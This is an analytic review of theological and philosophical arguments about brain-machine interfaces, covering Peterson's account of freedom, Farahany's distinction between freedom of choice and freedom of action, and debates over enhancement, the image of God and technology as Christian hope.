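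Peterson concedes to Spezio that the question is "what kind of compatibilist I am". He calls himself a "deep" physicalist, committed to scientific explanation but expecting science to discover new principles, especially about consciousness. On this view, nobody can yet say whether a complete account of the brain would be deterministic. He adds that being limited is different from being determined. He has no wings, for example, but he can still fly in an aeroplane.

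Peterson thinks metaphysical freedom would have to be neither determined nor random nor a mixture of the two, and that nobody knows what that would be. He prefers to start from "empirical freedom", the experience of acting because one wills to, and he maintains that this experience is accurate. But he defines it inconsistently. In one place it means only that the conscious self causes the action, which a determinist could accept. Elsewhere he says the self's part is "not fully determined by antecedent events", which is close to the metaphysical freedom he set aside. He does not answer Spezio's complaint about Christian theology.

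### Freedom of choice and freedom of action

A recent article tests these ideas on people who have implants. Settimo (2025), in *The Use of Brain–Machine Interfaces in Human and Nonhuman Beings*, takes up a distinction made by the law and ethics scholar Nita Farahany. Freedom of choice is freedom over one's preferences and desires. Freedom of action means being able to intend an act, carry it out without obstacles and identify with the result. Someone may be unable to help craving chocolate cake but can still decide whether to pick up the fork. Farahany ties moral and legal responsibility to freedom of action. (Settimo also cites Peterson's 2005 article, but only among the sources for the fact that monkeys have moved artificial arms through such interfaces.)

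Farahany's main example is Tim Hemmes, a paralysed man who learned to move a robotic arm through a brain implant. He had to practise deliberately for weeks, starting with a cursor on a screen, until he could produce brain activity that moved the arm as he intended. Thinking "move up" or letting his brain work it out was not enough. He regarded the arm's movements as his own actions. Farahany concludes that conscious willing is a necessary cause of intentional action, and Settimo adds that the movements were not just the output of a deterministic brain.

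The case fits Peterson's view well, since Hemmes gained a new freedom by learning to work within the limits of his neurons and the device. It also supports the claim that conscious effort makes a difference better than Flanagan's argument does. Settimo's further conclusion does not follow, because practice has causes and effects too, and a determinist would expect weeks of practice to change a brain.

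Settimo extends the argument to monkeys. Two monkeys learned to control a pair of virtual arms within fifteen days, and Settimo infers that they have freedom of action and therefore morality in an "embryonic stage". Farahany reserves responsibility for beings who can want to be moved by some of their desires rather than others. The experiment shows that the monkeys had intentions, but not that they could judge those intentions.

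Farahany's distinction helps sort Peterson's evidence. Prozac changes what people want, while Hemmes's implant changed what he could do. Damasio's patients are harder to classify because they can move freely and say what they ought to do, but cannot reliably do it. If Damasio is right about the cause, an implant that altered only someone's feelings could also weaken their freedom of action.

Suppose a brain implant relieves a cautious man's depression but also makes him reckless, a case neither Peterson nor Settimo discusses. He gambles away his savings and feels the decision was entirely his. He seems to pass Farahany's test, although the device may have changed what he is willing to identify with. Peterson's answer to people who blame their brains also seems to apply, so once the implant is part of how the man normally functions, he cannot treat it as something separate that acted in his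 place. But a clinician can change an implant's settings, perhaps without the man's knowledge. Peterson says that freedom includes choosing between alternatives without coercion, so on his view it would matter a great deal who controls the settings.

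## How other theologians judge joining people to machines

Peterson and others wrote about this subject in the same issue of *Dialog*. Midson (2015), in *The Cyborg and the Human*, lists Peterson's article in volume 44, number 4, on pages 337 to 346, directly before Herzfeld's. Papers by Michael Spezio and Ted Peters come later in the issue. Herzfeld's paper does not discuss Gregory Peterson. It cites James C. Peterson, who wrote a book on the ethics of genetic intervention and thought that deliberately enhancing human abilities could be appropriate. Nobody appears to have published a detailed reply to Gregory Peterson's article.

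### Implants, virtual worlds and imagined people

Herzfeld worries more about video games than about implants. An implant brings the computer to the body and helps someone act in the ordinary world, while a game takes the person into a virtual world that shapes their mind. Herzfeld thinks joining people to machines through games raises far more ethical and religious questions because it is already common. In a 2003 survey of 778 school students, 87% said they played regularly. She also cites a study at Aachen of 13 men who played violent games for about two hours a day. During the fights, brain areas associated with aggression became more active, and the researcher speculated that long-term play would strengthen this pattern.

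The scans are thin evidence of lasting harm, since they recorded only what happened during play. Herzfeld's better point is that a device can change its user without entering the skull, and this does not depend on violence. In another study she cites, practised players became better at noticing changes in what they saw. A critic who objects to brain implants but not to years of gaming may be more worried about the surgery than the mind. But Herzfeld's contrast between games and implants is too favourable to implants. She quotes a neurosurgeon's warning that a sensory implant may interfere with the brain, so some of her concern about games should also apply to implants.

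In *Brain and Machine* (2005), Spezio, who had criticised Peterson's account of freedom a year earlier, argues that people who debate brain-machine interfaces picture a future and the humans who will live in it. These pictures are central to the debate, he argues, though people seldom acknowledge them. Before people choose anything about a device, they have already chosen how to regard the others it will affect. Spezio calls this "minding the other" and thinks it limits the later choice.

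The debate offers some support for this. The enhanced person in Herzfeld's paper is usually a soldier, while transhumanists usually imagine a volunteer who becomes wiser and healthier. Someone picturing an ambulance worker might judge the same exoskeleton differently. Spezio's point does not show which picture is right, but it is a good reason to listen to people who already have implants. *Brain-Computer Interface Technology’s Impact on Human Personhood, Identity, and Dignity*, an essay in *Dignitas*, draws on interviews with some of them. They said they felt more human with the device and were still the same person. Patients who had to give theirs up felt a deep sense of loss.

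### Whether the image lies in function or relationship

Herzfeld objects to enhancement mainly because it treats a person as "merely and entirely functional", since an enhancing device exists to increase what someone can do. She expects that only the wealthy and people with the right military ties would get one, so it would divide people instead of bringing them together. She also follows the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who connected sin with the pride of wanting to be self-sufficient and in control. He warned that people who seek power over matter soon seek power over other people. Herzfeld sees an example in the American army, which recruits and trains soldiers with video games, and whose soldiers who lose limbs come home as candidates for computerised replacements. She thinks both technologies make it easier to avoid a sober view of the war.

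The argument about access concerns distribution, so a health service that offered an implant to everyone would answer it. Unequal access to therapy also divides people. The argument about mastery is more fundamental, but it assumes that function and relationship are more separate than they are. Barth counts giving help among the marks of relationship, and the engineers who built the BLEEX exoskeleton expected firefighters and rescue crews to use it. A firefighter who wears one to carry a stranger out of a burning building is using more than normal strength in the kind of relationship Barth described.

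Midson criticises the functional reading for a different reason. It still assumes the fixed human essence that it seems to replace with a task, because only a creature that already has power over other creatures can carry out that task. The reading also gives little practical guidance. On some dairy farms in Hokkaido, machines manage the cows so closely that one researcher describes the animals as hybrids, while the farms' publicity shows them roaming freely. The command to rule over the animals does not settle whether this is good stewardship.

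Midson prefers the relational reading of the image of God, provided it does not assume that human beings are complete before they enter into relationships. He would include relationships with animals and machines. Widening the image makes it less informative about people, as does Peterson's 1999 proposal that all of nature images God.

The Dignitas essay combines the substantive, functional and relational readings but puts the substantive one first, because only a creature with certain qualities could represent God or relate to God in a uniquely human way. It holds that everyone bears the image by belonging to the human race that began with Adam. A brain injury limits how fully someone can express the image but does not remove it, and a speech implant helps a paralysed person express an image they never lost. This neatly avoids ranking people, since only the expression of the image comes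 in degrees. But it leaves unclear why an enhancement could not let someone express the image even more fully.

Peterson is closest to the combined position, because he suggested in 2008 that representing God may require both reason and relationship. He would probably reject the essay's claim that humans have qualities no other creature has, since he thinks humans differ from other primates only in degree.

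The relational reading also leaves open who can enter the relationship. Staley (2011), in *Imago Dei in Machina*, limits it to beings with human bodies. Staley argues that humans are unique because of God's relationship with embodied persons, whose bodies God created and will raise, and that only God has the authority to make something a person by relating to it as one. Staley therefore excludes humanoid robots from the community of persons and rejects any transformation that would separate body and soul.

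Mercer (2020), in *A Theological Embrace of Transhuman and Posthuman Beings*, draws on the apostle Paul to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. God's covenant with Abraham required circumcision, which alters the body. Paul's opponents wanted Gentile converts to be circumcised too, but Paul successfully argued that God's grace and their faith were enough. Mercer infers that Christianity is flexible enough to accept new kinds of believer, perhaps including cyborgs, artificial minds and people who have copied their minds onto computers. He argues that God would be their creator too, working through humans, whom Hefner calls "created co-creators". He also mentions Pope Francis's remark that he would baptise Martians if they asked.

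Mercer's precedent is strong for cyborgs, because a person with an implant was a human being before the operation, and Paul writes in the same letter to the Galatians that neither circumcision nor uncircumcision counts for anything. The precedent is much weaker for artificial minds, because Paul removed a condition for people whom everyone already thought capable of faith. Mercer acknowledges that Gentiles were unquestionably human, and leaves open whether the new beings would have free will or share in humanity's fallen state. Staley has the reverse difficulty, because if God alone decides who is a person, it is hard to see how a theologian can know that God will never relate to a new kind of being in this way.

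### Whether enhancement differs from therapy

Herzfeld accepts therapy as part of the Christian call to heal the sick but is uneasy about devices that go beyond it. Tanton (2025), in *Extending the Transhuman Person*, argues that therapy and enhancement differ only in degree. He compares two ways to help an untrained person fly a helicopter. In the film *The Matrix*, an operator loads the skill directly into someone's brain. The US Navy has developed a vest that gives similar help from outside the body. When the helicopter tilts, the vest puffs air against that side of the wearer's body, and it can turn the wearer's corrective movement into a steering command. Tanton sees no reason to count loading the skill into the brain as an enhancement but not wearing the vest.

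Tanton takes from the philosopher Andy Clark the idea that people are "natural-born cyborgs", because human thinking has always relied on tools. Clark has also made the bolder claim that a notebook can literally be part of someone's mind. Tanton's argument does not depend on that claim, and he uses a comparison from the philosopher Kim Sterelny to explain why. Human teeth and guts suit a diet of cooked food, but nobody thinks a soup pot is part of the digestive system. Similarly, tools can support thinking without being part of the mind.

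Tanton's most original step is to include religious practices among these tools. Prayer beads keep count, which frees the person praying to attend to something else. Many rituals involve moving together, and experiments have found that people who rock in chairs or march in time with each other form closer bonds than people who make the same movements out of time. Tanton concludes that theologians already belong to communities that enhance their members, so they cannot reject all enhancement. If they object to a new device, they have to show how it differs from the tools they accept.

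This conclusion depends heavily on how Tanton defines enhancement. He counts anything that creates or increases a capacity, so prayer beads qualify almost automatically. They would not qualify if enhancement meant raising an ability above the normal human level. A person can also put them down at any time. But the example of moving together weakens Herzfeld's case, because it increases people's capacity for fellowship without turning them in on themselves. Tanton notes that the same mechanism is probably at work in military drills, which is unlikely to reassure Herzfeld.

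Therapy can be contentious too. In *The Image of God as Techno Sapiens*, Jackelén (2002) distinguishes between repairing damage from an accident, correcting a condition present from birth, and improving healthy people. She points out that giving cochlear implants to children born deaf, a form of correction, could eventually make sign language a dead language like Latin, a prospect the deaf community does not welcome.

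The Dignitas essay describes a patient with an implant that used artificial intelligence, who stopped listening to her own instincts and eventually let the system prompt her decisions. The essay expresses much less concern about headsets that healthy people might wear to improve their memory, because these need no surgery and, it argues, do not threaten anyone's identity. If that is right, whether a device is meant for therapy or enhancement tells us little about how dangerous it is, and the essay's advice to judge each device separately is sensible.

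It nevertheless objects to enhancing people beyond natural biological limits, arguing that God set those limits. Winyard, in *Transhumanism*, also accuses transhumanists of wanting to overturn boundaries that God established. To use this argument against a particular implant, a theologian has to say which limits God meant to be permanent. Tanton makes that harder by pointing out that tool use is older than the human species, so there was never a human nature without technology. But an ancient practice can still be wrong, and Tanton himself separates the claim that people have always used technology from the claim that they should use more of it.

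In his openly available papers, Peterson does not say whether he thinks the line matters. He comes closest when discussing Prozac, where he doubts that a drug could set a person's priorities. That is a separate concern from whether the drug raises someone's confidence above a normal level. This suggests he would care more about what an enhancement is for, but the discussion is short and about a drug, so it may not apply to implants.

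### Whether technology can serve Christian hope

According to the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology's *Theology and Technology*, David Noble traced the wish to build a better world through technology from the medieval philosopher Erigena, through monks, Columbus and Newton, to astronauts and transhumanists. If he is right, Christians who complain that transhumanism imitates religion are partly objecting to an idea from their own tradition.

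Jackelén finds some support for the hope in the Gospel of Matthew. When John the Baptist sends from prison to ask whether Jesus is the Messiah, Jesus tells the messengers to report that the blind see, the lame walk, the deaf hear, the dead rise and the poor receive good news. Neural implants are beginning to do some of these things. Jackelén therefore thinks the development of "techno sapiens", a successor to *Homo sapiens* that merges biology with electronics, might count as a step towards the kingdom of God. She sees no theological reason to reject it in principle.

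Jackelén worries about whether the technology is good news for the poor. She asks who will benefit from it and who will pay for it, and fears that unequal access could even split the human species into separate branches. In one popular report on implants, she counted twelve people who had them. Ten were men or boys, all success stories. One of the two women was an unnamed Parkinson's patient who suffered from depression after the treatment. Jackelén grants that this may be a coincidence, and a single magazine article proves little. But her question about who benefits is a good one, and unlike Herzfeld's worry about access, it applies to therapy as much as to enhancement.

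Jackelén also explains where the two hopes differ. Scientists and theologians both find human beings imperfect, but scientists conclude that people need improvement, while theologians conclude that they need forgiveness and transformation. Improving someone's memory does not provide forgiveness. She adds that creativity often comes from imperfection, and she counts such creativity among the marks of the image of God. This is a reason to distrust the ideal of a perfect being, but not a reason to preserve any particular defect. Nobody would leave dementia untreated to protect creativity, and a person with several implants would still make plenty of mistakes.

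The difference is sharpest over death. Kurzweil expects people to survive as software, as long as they make regular backups. In *The Soul of Trans-Humanism* (2005), Peters compares such hopes with several Christian theories of the soul, from dualism, in which the soul is distinct from the body, to materialism. He concludes that a person should be understood in terms of relationships, and that the soul's relation to God decides resurrection. An advantage of this view is that Christian hope would not depend on how the mind relates to the brain. God could still raise the dead if the mind cannot exist without the brain, and copying a mind would not achieve the resurrection Christians hope for.

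Peters's answer is clearer about who raises the dead than about what makes the risen person the same as the one who died. It also does not obviously exclude an uploaded mind. Someone who agreed with Mercer that God could relate to such a being might use Peters's argument to claim that it, too, could hope for resurrection.

In *Techno-Secularism, Religion, and the Created Co-Creator*, Peters says that communities of faith have a positive responsibility to use science and technology towards the ends that God has set. In his 2018 paper, he finds that his own anticipatory understanding of the image of God and the idea of the created co-creator are especially open to technological change. But he insists that greater intelligence will not turn sinners into saints, because only grace can do that. Elsewhere he writes that only love has the power to transform people, and he faults transhumanists for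 expecting intelligence to do it.

Mercer goes further and suggests that technology can be "a means of grace". He also regards it as neutral, good or bad depending on how people direct it. The two claims are compatible, since Christians think God acts through ordinary things such as the water of baptism. But they generally believe God has promised to act through baptism, and Mercer does not identify a similar promise about implants.

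Tanton accepts the main theological objection to transhumanism, that sin goes deeper than suffering and death. If people's desires are misdirected, they cannot rely on their own reason to choose the right improvements. But he disagrees with Steve Donaldson, co-editor of a book of Christian perspectives on transhumanism, who suspects that cognitive enhancement would have little effect on whether people become more like Christ. Tanton replies that worship and ritual are enhancements too, and that they clearly shape the people who take part.

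This is a fair reply about ritual, but it does not show that an electrode could do the same. People take part in a ritual and learn it through practice, whereas stimulation can change a patient without that effort. The Dignitas essay notes that electrical stimulation for Parkinson's disease can make patients more willing to take risks, an unintended change of character.

Peterson seems closest to Peters on this question, because Peterson includes the body in salvation but looks to God for the final transformation. On this view, an implant could help heal someone without having to save them. In his freely available papers, Peterson does not discuss whether an implant could also help a person grow into the image of God.
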